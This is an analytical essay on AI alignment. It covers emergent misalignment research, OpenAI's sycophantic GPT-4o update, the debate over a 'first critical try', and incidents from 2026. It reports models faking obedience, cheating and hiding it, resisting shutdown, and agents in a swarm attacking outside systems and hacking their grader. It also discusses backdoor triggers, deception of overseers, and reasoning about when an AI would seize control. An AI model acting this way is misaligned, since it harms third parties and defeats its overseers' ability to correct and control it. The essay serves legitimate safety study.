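The objection most relevant to unforeseen harm is that a theory of weights and learning rates is too fine-grained to capture how a model behaves. Proponents of learning mechanics reply by dividing the study of AI models into levels like those of physics, biology and psychology. Learning mechanics is the physics and is furthest from the psychology, which covers a model's abilities, personality and goals. Between them is *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to find out what the parts of a trained network do. They call this "largely a qualitative science" that relies more on human judgement than on mathematical laws. The most exact theory therefore describes the level where few people expect the harm to appear.

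### Shaping behaviour through data

In AI, *alignment* means making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that most alignment methods work by changing the data a model learns from, either by adding example answers for it to imitate or by having people rate its own answers. The data changes the model's internal structure, which determines how the model behaves in situations the data did not cover. Developers control the data and can observe some of the resulting behavior, but they have no good theory of how the data changes the structure or how the structure determines the behavior.

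One might hope that good enough data would solve the problem. A result from the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's work on learning suggests a reason to doubt it. Imagine a learner choosing between the behaviour its developers intended and a simpler substitute that fits the data nearly as well. If it follows the rules of probability, then to a good approximation it prefers whichever has the lower value of

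n × loss + λ × ln(n)

where n is the number of examples and λ measures how complicated the solution is. Suppose the substitute has a loss 0.01 higher but a λ that is 10 lower. With 1,000 examples, the substitute's extra error costs it 10 and its simplicity saves it 69, so the learner prefers it. The two are level at about 9,100 examples. With 100,000 the substitute's extra error costs it 1,000 against a saving of 115, and the intended behaviour wins easily. With too few examples, then, a learner can settle on the wrong behaviour even when every example is correct.

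Real training does not follow these rules exactly, but in one experiment on small networks it did move first towards a simpler solution and later towards a more complicated and more accurate one. The simpler solution is not always the dangerous one, because in this experiment it was a general method, while the more complicated solution had memorised the data.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that alignment requires an understanding of how data shapes a model. They argue that trial and error will not be enough, on the grounds that engineers needed thermodynamics to make steam engines safe at high pressures. The American record only partly supports this, since much of the improvement in safety there came from a locked valve and a yearly water test, which required hardly any theory. Their nuclear example is better, because Fermi's group would have had no reason to trust its control rods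 without knowing about delayed neutrons.

### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged rash decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, began restoring the previous version on Monday, and finished about a day later.

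OpenAI explained in its longer account that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal carries 90 per cent of the weight and users' ratings carry the rest, the honest answer gets 0.77 overall and the flattering one 0.63. If the main signal's share falls to 60 per cent, they get 0.68 and 0.72, and training begins to favour flattery. This happens whenever users' ratings carry more than a third of the weight. Two changes that would each keep users' ratings below a third on their own would both pass their own tests, but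 together they could raise the weight enough for training to favour flattery.

OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and it released the update because users had responded well. Whether people liked an answer was part of both what OpenAI trained for and how it checked the result. John Wentworth described this kind of failure, in which a measure replaces the goal.

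OpenAI partly anticipated the harm. It says that its staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for the model discouraged flattery, but the staff did not predict that this update would cause it. A test for flattery would probably have caught the problem without any theory of neural networks. OpenAI has since said that it will add such a test and will let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the quantitative results are good.

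The episode went fairly well as trial and error, because the failure was visible within days and OpenAI could restore the old version, though it could not undo the effects of any advice people had already acted on. Tracing the cause was harder. OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment, and outsiders have only the company's account of what happened. Experts told Fortune (2025) that flattery was a problem across the industry and that fully solving it would take larger changes in how companies develop and train models.

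### Insecure code and unrelated questions

About two months before that update, Jan Betley and colleagues had reported a stranger result. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model about subjects other than programming. One reply to a request for three philosophical thoughts was that AIs are superior to humans and should enslave them, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts. On a chosen set of open-ended questions, about one answer in five was of this kind. They called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

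Their controls, summarised in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), ruled out the simplest explanations. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Much the same insecure code also had no such effect when the request presented it as educational, which suggests that it mattered what the code implied about whoever was supplying it.

Few experts seem to have expected this. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the researchers found the effect by chance and surveyed AI safety researchers before publishing. They mixed their real results with other possible ones and asked how surprising each would be. Respondents found the real results highly surprising. A forecast made before the experiment would be better evidence, but not revealing which results were real makes it harder for people to claim they knew all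 along.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they produced 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They counted a model's answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical. Training on any set of wrong answers caused misalignment, slightly more when the errors were subtle, and training on correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad advice about cars listed robbing a bank first when asked for quick ways to make money.

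They also trained the model o3-mini by rewarding wrong answers, without showing it any examples to copy, and it became misaligned too. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than a written example. They concluded that the bad behaviour probably draws on something already present in the model.

Later studies have found the effect in many other models, but at very different rates. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers 27, 35 and 27 per cent of the time, on 168 prompts unrelated to their training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared training on secure and insecure code in four model families, and alignment fell after training on insecure code in all four. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites earlier work that found no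 effect from insecure code in one mid-sized model. In its own tests of models with between 4 billion and 671 billion weights, those better aligned at the start tended to deteriorate more (correlation −0.60), though the paper warns that such models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

*Position* (2026), a critique, casts doubt on the lower reported rates of misalignment. It fine-tuned models on harmless but unusual preferences. Of the coherent answers, 5.9 per cent counted as misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 4.5 per cent after training on a taste for toilet humour and the like. Another group had reported 4 per cent for malicious code. A rate of about 5 per cent may therefore be due only to the fine-tuning being unusual, though a rate of 30 per cent is harder to explain that way.

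### Explanations that led to remedies

Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder* to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. This is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. They picked the 1,000 of its 2.1 million features whose activity had risen most after training on bad answers, then artificially strengthened each one in the original model to see what it did. Ten of them strongly influenced misalignment.

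The most powerful feature was most active on passages spoken by morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. When the researchers strengthened it, ordinary GPT-4o gave malicious answers. When they weakened it in the misaligned models, malicious answers became rarer, and they almost disappeared in the model trained on insecure code. Because the researchers changed the feature themselves, this is better evidence that it affects the behaviour than a correlation would be.

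One explanation for why training on bad code or bad advice changes a model's behavior elsewhere is that the model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. A villainous character is more likely to produce such examples, so training on them strengthens that character, including its other habits. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) suggests that developers ask what sort of person would be good at the task in the training data and how that person would behave elsewhere. The theory is rough, but developers can use it to make predictions about untried conditions. It fits the educational control, since a teacher who supplies flawed code on request isn't acting villainously. It does not obviously explain why some models are immune.

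Later studies supported and extended this explanation. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported that training on bad advice also weakens a feature linked to the model's usual role as an assistant. Restoring that feature alone brought misalignment below 1 per cent in every misaligned model tested, and the answers still made sense. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four models with public weights. Strengthening a single feature made up to 62 per cent of answers misaligned. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

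The simplest remedy was more training. Training OpenAI's insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to zero. Training it on correct health advice worked almost as well, although in a broader test some kinds of bad behaviour did not fully return to their original level. Someone could have tried this without a theory of characters, so its success is weak evidence for the value of understanding.

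The early warning depends much more on the explanation. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. Misaligned answers appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was wrong. The villain feature became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, although the ordinary test still showed no misalignment. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, which scored zero for misalignment on the main test but had become more deceptive on others. Like the neutron count in Fermi's pile, the feature's activity changed before the dangerous behaviour began. Fermi could calculate the point at which his reading would signal danger, but nobody can yet do that for a feature. The researchers also acknowledge that their case was easy, because they already knew which behaviour to look for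 and the fine-tuning was brief.

OpenAI published its explanation about four months after Betley and colleagues announced the effect. The failure of the Navy's lime juice took far longer to explain. It helped that the AI researchers could produce the failure whenever they liked, measure it the same day and look inside the model, and that their test models could not hurt anybody. This is good evidence that experiments can quickly lead to a useful theory. It is also evidence that the experiment had to come first, since nobody had the theory until there was a strange result to explain. For premise 4, this favours running small, contained trials over waiting for a theory without them.

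The remedies may be less complete than they look. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested an obvious one, mixing harmless data with the insecure code used in training. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all seemed aligned on the standard questions, whatever the mixture. But misaligned answers returned when the researchers added an instruction that made the conversation look like a programming session, and they were more common in models trained on a higher share of insecure code. Similarly, Betley and colleagues had already found that models trained to write insecure code only after a certain trigger phrase misbehaved only when the phrase was present. A developer who tested the models trained on mixed data with only the standard questions would have concluded that the mixture was safe, even though many users of such models are programmers.

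## Whether superhuman AI must be understood before it is built

Researchers could study the models that turned malicious after training on insecure code, and then delete them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, worry about AI that nobody would be able to delete. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they predict that a *superintelligence*, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, will kill everyone if people build it with anything like today's methods and understanding. They want governments to shut down all work that could lead to one.

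### Before and after

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page on the book's website, divides the development of AI into two periods, before and after an AI exists that could kill everyone if it preferred to.

1. Developers can safely test alignment methods only on AI that is too weak to do irreversible harm.
2. The same methods must then work on AI that is strong enough to do it.
3. Strong AI will differ from weak AI in ways that affect whether the methods work, so developers need a theory to know whether their results carry over.
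4. Nobody has such a theory.

The *first critical try* is the first time the methods have to work on strong AI in conditions where failure would be catastrophic and irreversible. Trials can often extend the range of tested conditions, but the condition that matters here is a real opportunity for the AI to take over, and nobody can test that and be sure of surviving.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare such tests to making a colleague, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would be a good dictator of the country. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching him and could still beat him up or refuse him the job, so the test reveals little about what he would do if he could order the army to intimidate parliament.

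Developers could try to trick a weaker AI into believing that it had a chance to seize control. The trick would work only on a gullible AI, and an AI that has merely heard about a weapon is in a different position from one that has built it and knows in detail how it works. With a good theory of how the AI thinks, developers could work out which laboratory conditions would put it in the same state of mind as a real opportunity. Propeller designers used theory in this way. But nobody would have tested the theory on an AI that had a real opportunity. The AI might also change as it grew more capable, or design successors that worked differently inside.

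Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to proposals for several superintelligences to police one another. People could rehearse the arrangement with weak AI, but they would get only one attempt with superintelligences.

The book also compares alignment to building space probes. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) explains that defects in a probe often show up only after launch, when it is too far away to fix. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that probes sometimes work the first time anyway, and attribute this to reliable tools and theories that predict well. The example therefore supports a demand for theory but does not suggest that alignment is impossible in principle.

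They also concede that a very good theory might not be enough. Newtonian mechanics passed thousands of tests, but it would fail if used to send cargo to a distant planet at close to the speed of light. Newton's formula for the energy of a moving object is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. The correct formula, from Einstein's theory of relativity, is (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1 ÷ √(1 − v²/c²).

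| Speed | Energy needed, compared with Newton's figure |
|---|---|
| 30 km a second (the Earth's speed round the Sun) | The same to within 1 part in 100 million |
| 10% of the speed of light | 0.8% more |
| 50% | 24% more |
| 90% | 3.2 times as much |
| 99% | 12 times as much |

Before Einstein, astronomers had only small hints that Newton's theory was wrong. One was that Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifted by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than the theory could explain. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who offer humanity great wealth for making a delivery at speeds where Newton's theory breaks down, and who will destroy humanity if the delivery fails. A regulator would have to refuse permission because of Mercury's orbit, over the protests of scientists with an enormous body of evidence for Newton's theory. Soares concludes that people should ask as little as possible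 of the first powerful AI, since an incomplete theory can be enough for a modest task, as Newtonian mechanics is for putting a satellite into orbit.

### Faults that tests do not show

Weak AI may also look safer than it is. John Wentworth argues that training on human ratings hides faults as well as removing them. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 answers contain a serious fault, and raters notice 80 of them. If training gets rid of those 80, the raters' count falls to zero while 20 faulty answers remain. Training may also teach the model to make some faults harder to spot. If 20 of the 80 become hidden instead of being removed, the total of hidden faults doubles to 40, and the raters still count none.

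A similar problem affects motives. Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) rejects much of Yudkowsky's case but agrees that, above some level of ability, a very wide range of motives would lead an AI to do well in training. An AI that wanted something quite different from its developers could see that good results were the way to keep its influence. Developers could then learn little about its motives from its good behaviour. Under the 3/n rule, a million trials without misbehaviour would be strong evidence that an AI rarely misbehaves when it has no chance of taking over, but they wouldn't show what it would do if it had one.

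When tests produce a warning, someone has to know how to read it. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe *Titan*, a submersible in which OceanGate took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. When people said its carbon-fibre hull would fail, the company pointed to the hull's acoustic sensors and strain gauges. In January 2018, OceanGate's director of marine operations told management that monitoring was not enough because the hull could give way within milliseconds, and the company fired him.

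On 15 July 2022, passengers on OceanGate's Titan submersible heard a loud bang during the ascent, and the gauges recorded a lasting change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. Several more deep dives went well, but on 18 June 2023 the hull imploded and killed everyone aboard. Unlike Fermi's group with its neutron count, OceanGate had no way to calculate which reading meant danger. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are in the same position. In controlled experiments, for example, models have tried to kill their operators, and researchers can't tell how much of this was scheming and how much was playing the part of an AI in a story.

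The comparison is fair about what researchers can understand of AI today, but less fair about what they could learn to understand. Engineers understood submersible hulls well enough to warn OceanGate beforehand and to work out afterwards what had gone wrong. OceanGate could have used existing theory, whereas AI developers would first have to find a theory to use.

### What people can learn before the critical try

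*On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) examines the claim, sometimes made, that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try and can't learn from failures. Christiano accepts that there will be a critical try but denies that people can learn nothing from the failures before it, and he accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the two claims.

Christiano argues that researchers can already build small models of the failures they fear, and that they have standards for understanding a model's internals that nobody can yet meet. He thinks they can also study in advance whether an AI would behave well only to deceive its overseers. Yudkowsky had argued that such deception would hide all the other problems. Christiano replies that this makes little difference to the odds of survival. If researchers fail to solve deception, the deception itself will kill people, and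 if they succeed, they can see the other problems and work on them.

Many researchers who favour experiments also doubt that anyone could find the theory without them. A chain of reasoning with 20 steps, each 95 per cent likely to be right, has only about a 36 per cent chance of being right throughout, and without experiments nobody finds out which step failed. Fields that lack fresh evidence tend to split into schools that argue for generations. People can also miss easy conclusions. Farmers had always known that offspring resemble their parents and that some animals breed more than others, yet nobody combined these facts into a theory of evolution by natural selection until the nineteenth century. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism came before radio, but he based it on decades of experiments, including Ampère's and Faraday's.

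On this view, researchers should deliberately give weak models dangerous faults, such as hidden goals or a habit of deceiving people, and learn to detect and remove them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried something like this. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others had to find it. More than one succeeded, some using tools for looking inside the model. This is encouraging, but developers can plant only faults they have thought of, and an AI strong enough to take over may have others that these experiments did not prepare them for.

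Christiano worries more about institutions. Engineers usually fix a problem because their product won't work until they do. A company can probably sell very valuable AI without solving alignment, so nothing forces it to solve the problem in time. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific one only somewhat harder. The history of leaded petrol is a reason to take the institutional problem seriously.

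Yudkowsky and Soares have a good answer to people who argue for building stronger AI because experiments are valuable. *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?* lists strange behaviour in existing models that nobody has fully explained. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened its users, and other models have faked obedience, cheated and tried to hide it, or resisted shutdown in experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is enough to keep researchers busy for decades. The claim that nobody could study alignment without building AI made somewhat more sense in 2015. Now that researchers have plenty to study, the value of experiments is a reason to experiment on existing models.

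### Whether the danger would arrive suddenly

Kraus objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect a clean break between AI weak enough to study and AI strong enough to be fatal. They may be assuming that machine intelligence will jump past some threshold, as human intelligence jumped past that of chimpanzees. Christiano thinks such a jump unlikely. Developers keep training their models as ability gradually rises, so on his account no method has to carry over directly from very weak AI to very strong AI. A weaker AI is also unlikely to be hiding great abilities, because training rewards models that do impressive things.

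The Newtonian example is weaker against this reply than it first looks, because the error in Newton's theory grows smoothly with speed. Engineers who sent each probe a little faster than the last would have noticed the error while it was still small, since a probe at a tenth of the speed of light needs almost 1 per cent more energy than the theory predicts. The aliens' bargain is deadly because it requires a single jump from planetary speeds to nearly the speed of light.

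However, behaviour can change abruptly even when ability grows smoothly. Imagine an AI that gets 4 units of whatever it wants by behaving well, 10 if it tries to seize control and succeeds, and nothing if it tries and fails. If p is its chance of success, trying is worth 10p on average, so it should try only when p is above 40 per cent. Developers could watch p rise from 5 to 35 per cent over several generations of AI that all behaved well, but the next generation, with a 45 per cent chance of success, would try to seize control.

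That AI always judges its chances correctly, but real ones would not. If one run in 10,000 badly overestimated its chances, a company that made a million runs a day would see about 100 failed attempts to seize control daily, long before any attempt was likely to succeed. Christiano expects this kind of evidence. But it would not settle what to do next, because training on those failures might make the AI less willing to seize control, or only better at judging when it would succeed. The two results would look alike until the AI had a real opportunity, and telling them apart before then would require understanding what the training had changed inside it.

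The two sides also use different analogies to judge how far good behaviour carries over to new situations. Yudkowsky and Soares point to evolution, which favoured people who had many children but produced people who like ice cream. Christiano prefers animal breeding, because breeders choose what they select for. He suspects that breeding humans for friendliness would produce friendly humans across the present range of human behaviour but might fail far beyond that range, and nobody knows where the equivalent limit lies for AI.

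### The trouble with getting a theory first

Even if developers agreed to wait for a theory, looking for one could make AI dangerous sooner. Soares has argued that the inside of a trained model is probably a mess of accidents and makeshift solutions. Researchers who made sense of it to learn how to direct the AI would also find its inefficiencies, and somebody would use those findings to make it more capable. He expects those gains to come before researchers learn how to direct it.

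The record so far partly supports him. The theory of learning rates has made large models cheaper to train without helping anyone predict their motives. But OpenAI's discovery of the features behind emergent misalignment suggested ways to detect and reduce malicious answers without obviously making models more capable. Nobody seems to have measured which kind of result is more common.

It is also hard to tell a good theory from a bad one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's alignment plans to the plans alchemists might have proposed in the year 1100 for turning lead into gold. There could have been half a dozen, none of which would have worked. A regulator would have no good way to choose among such plans. In the essay *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?*, a researcher who wants more theory complains that many theoretical projects are a thin excuse for scientists to pursue their old interests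 with AI money, and that people who have noticed this sometimes dismiss even modest new ideas as too theoretical.

Theories have to extrapolate, just as experiments do. A mathematical theory of how a superintelligence would behave rests on evidence from a world without one. Newtonian mechanics failed after two centuries of success, so a new theory of artificial minds could fail too. Since no method removes the uncertainty, a sensible aim for developers is to take smaller steps into untested conditions.

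- They could train each model to be only slightly more capable than the last, and only once they can show that the last one is aligned and explain why.
- They could write down what they expect a new ability to change, and check the same kind of forecast against past models.
- They could use weaker AI that they trust to watch the stronger one, and prepare computer networks and hospitals for failures.
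- They could wait between steps for as long as it takes to understand the results.

Fermi's group built its pile in much this way, but it had good reason to think each step was small enough to be safe. AI developers don't know how large a step is safe, and a small increase in ability might be enough to make rebelling worthwhile for an AI. Smaller steps would still leave less to chance than large ones. But they put a developer at a greater disadvantage when a competitor is taking large ones, so the plan depends on an agreement among rivals that no developer can bring about alone.

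Many developers hope that AI will do much of this research. Christiano argues that AI will speed up work on alignment well before it is dangerous enough to take over, and that checking a solution is generally much easier than producing one. As Kraus reports, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve the problem by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell right answers from wrong ones in this field. Kraus finds the second claim rather bold. Mathematicians can often check proofs they could not have found, but a claim about how a superintelligence will behave is a prediction, and checking it may require the experiment everyone wants to avoid. AI is therefore more likely to help with the parts of the problem that people can test on weaker models.

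### What developers say

Developers mostly accept that they do not understand their models, but they disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about what follows. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, to arrive as a sudden break. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If that is right, developers can learn how to make the next system safe by releasing the current one and watching what happens, an approach OpenAI calls *iterative deployment*.

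The company contrasted this approach with its caution over GPT-2, an early language model. Miles Brundage, who used to lead its policy research and had worked on that release, accused it of rewriting history. He thought the caution was justified and entirely consistent with iterative deployment. According to Fortune (2025), he also thought the statement inclined the company to release a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Such evidence is hard to produce for a harm that nobody has seen yet.

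*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The burden of proof is on the developer. A developer writing a safety case for a much stronger model would have to explain why tests on weaker models still apply. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that nobody can honestly explain this for a superintelligence.

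Amodei was more open about ignorance in his 2025 essay than OpenAI had been in its statement. He wrote that people are right to be alarmed that developers do not understand their own creations. He said that trying to detect deceit by talking to a model is like asking a suspect whether he is a terrorist. He proposed interpretability research as the remedy. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion.

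Amodei hoped eventually for something like a brain scan that would reveal dishonesty or a desire for power in AI. In 2025 he said he would bet strongly on a reliable version within five to ten years. Anthropic had the more modest goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027. But Amodei also thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, which would be several years before the scan was ready. He called it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such AI works. He proposed speeding up the research and using export controls on chips to gain time, but did not propose waiting until the research succeeded.

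### The failures and pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI let some of its staff use a model trained to work on a single task for long periods. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company reports that the model failed in ways its existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of its full sequence of actions. It then restored limited access, and it counts the episode as evidence for iterative deployment.

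It is evidence for that, since OpenAI found the failures in limited use and changed its tests because of them. It also supports Yudkowsky and Soares on one point, because the tests OpenAI had before anyone used the model did not predict its behavior in use. Iteration made up for this because the failures were small enough to recover from.

A more serious failure came in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI models that act on computers by themselves, attacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program grading them, and that some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. He adds that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including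 at Anthropic.

In August, OpenAI tightened controls on its research systems after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal cyber tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began rewriting its safety rules.

Christiano had predicted that weaker AI would fail in visible ways before stronger AI could overpower anyone, and the Hugging Face attack fits that prediction. People survived it and could study it, and the company changed its practice within weeks. But the agents had escaped from what developers thought was a test. Yudkowsky and Soares grant, in the first step of their argument, that developers can safely test weak AI. They may be conceding too much if agents can attack strangers' computers during a test.

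Amodei reaches a conclusion close to theirs about what would happen next time. He thinks a more capable swarm, even if no worse aligned, could have done catastrophic damage, and that within six to twelve months a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. The July failure was survivable because the agents had limited abilities, and developers are working to remove those limits.

The pauses also support both sides. They show that a company can stop expensive training when something goes wrong, which some people had doubted. But OpenAI paused to strengthen its safeguards, which contain an AI without explaining its behavior, and nobody made a theory of the agents' motives a condition for resuming.

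### How much time to take

In the same essay, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if people used the time well. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would spend that time on running AI companies more carefully, on alignment and interpretability, and on longer testing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to set a slower pace.

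Amodei and Yudkowsky now agree that existing models offer a great deal to study, so they disagree largely about how long the study will take. If very powerful AI would otherwise arrive in 2027, a two-year delay would move it to 2029, a year before the earliest date in Amodei's 2025 bet on interpretability. Progress since then may have been faster than he expected. A tool that catches most problems would also be useful before one that catches nearly all of them exists, but it might miss a deceptive AI.

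In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and let independent evaluators work inside them. The laws would also set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. He still considers stopping or pausing neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

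Critics replied within days. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models. But Amodei's belief about a much stronger AI is a forecast about untested conditions, and so far he has offered no theory to support it.

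In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years. The United States' lead over China is much shorter, so he thinks a long slowdown probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate that agreement. If China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

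A two-year slowdown might be enough if people could solve alignment largely by testing, as engineers did with the F-1 injector. It would probably be too short if developers first had to find the laws that govern how minds change as they grow more capable. Nobody knows which kind of problem alignment is. Anthropic has promised to stop if building superhuman AI safely proves impossible, but this is reassuring only if the proof would come before the critical try, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that it would not.
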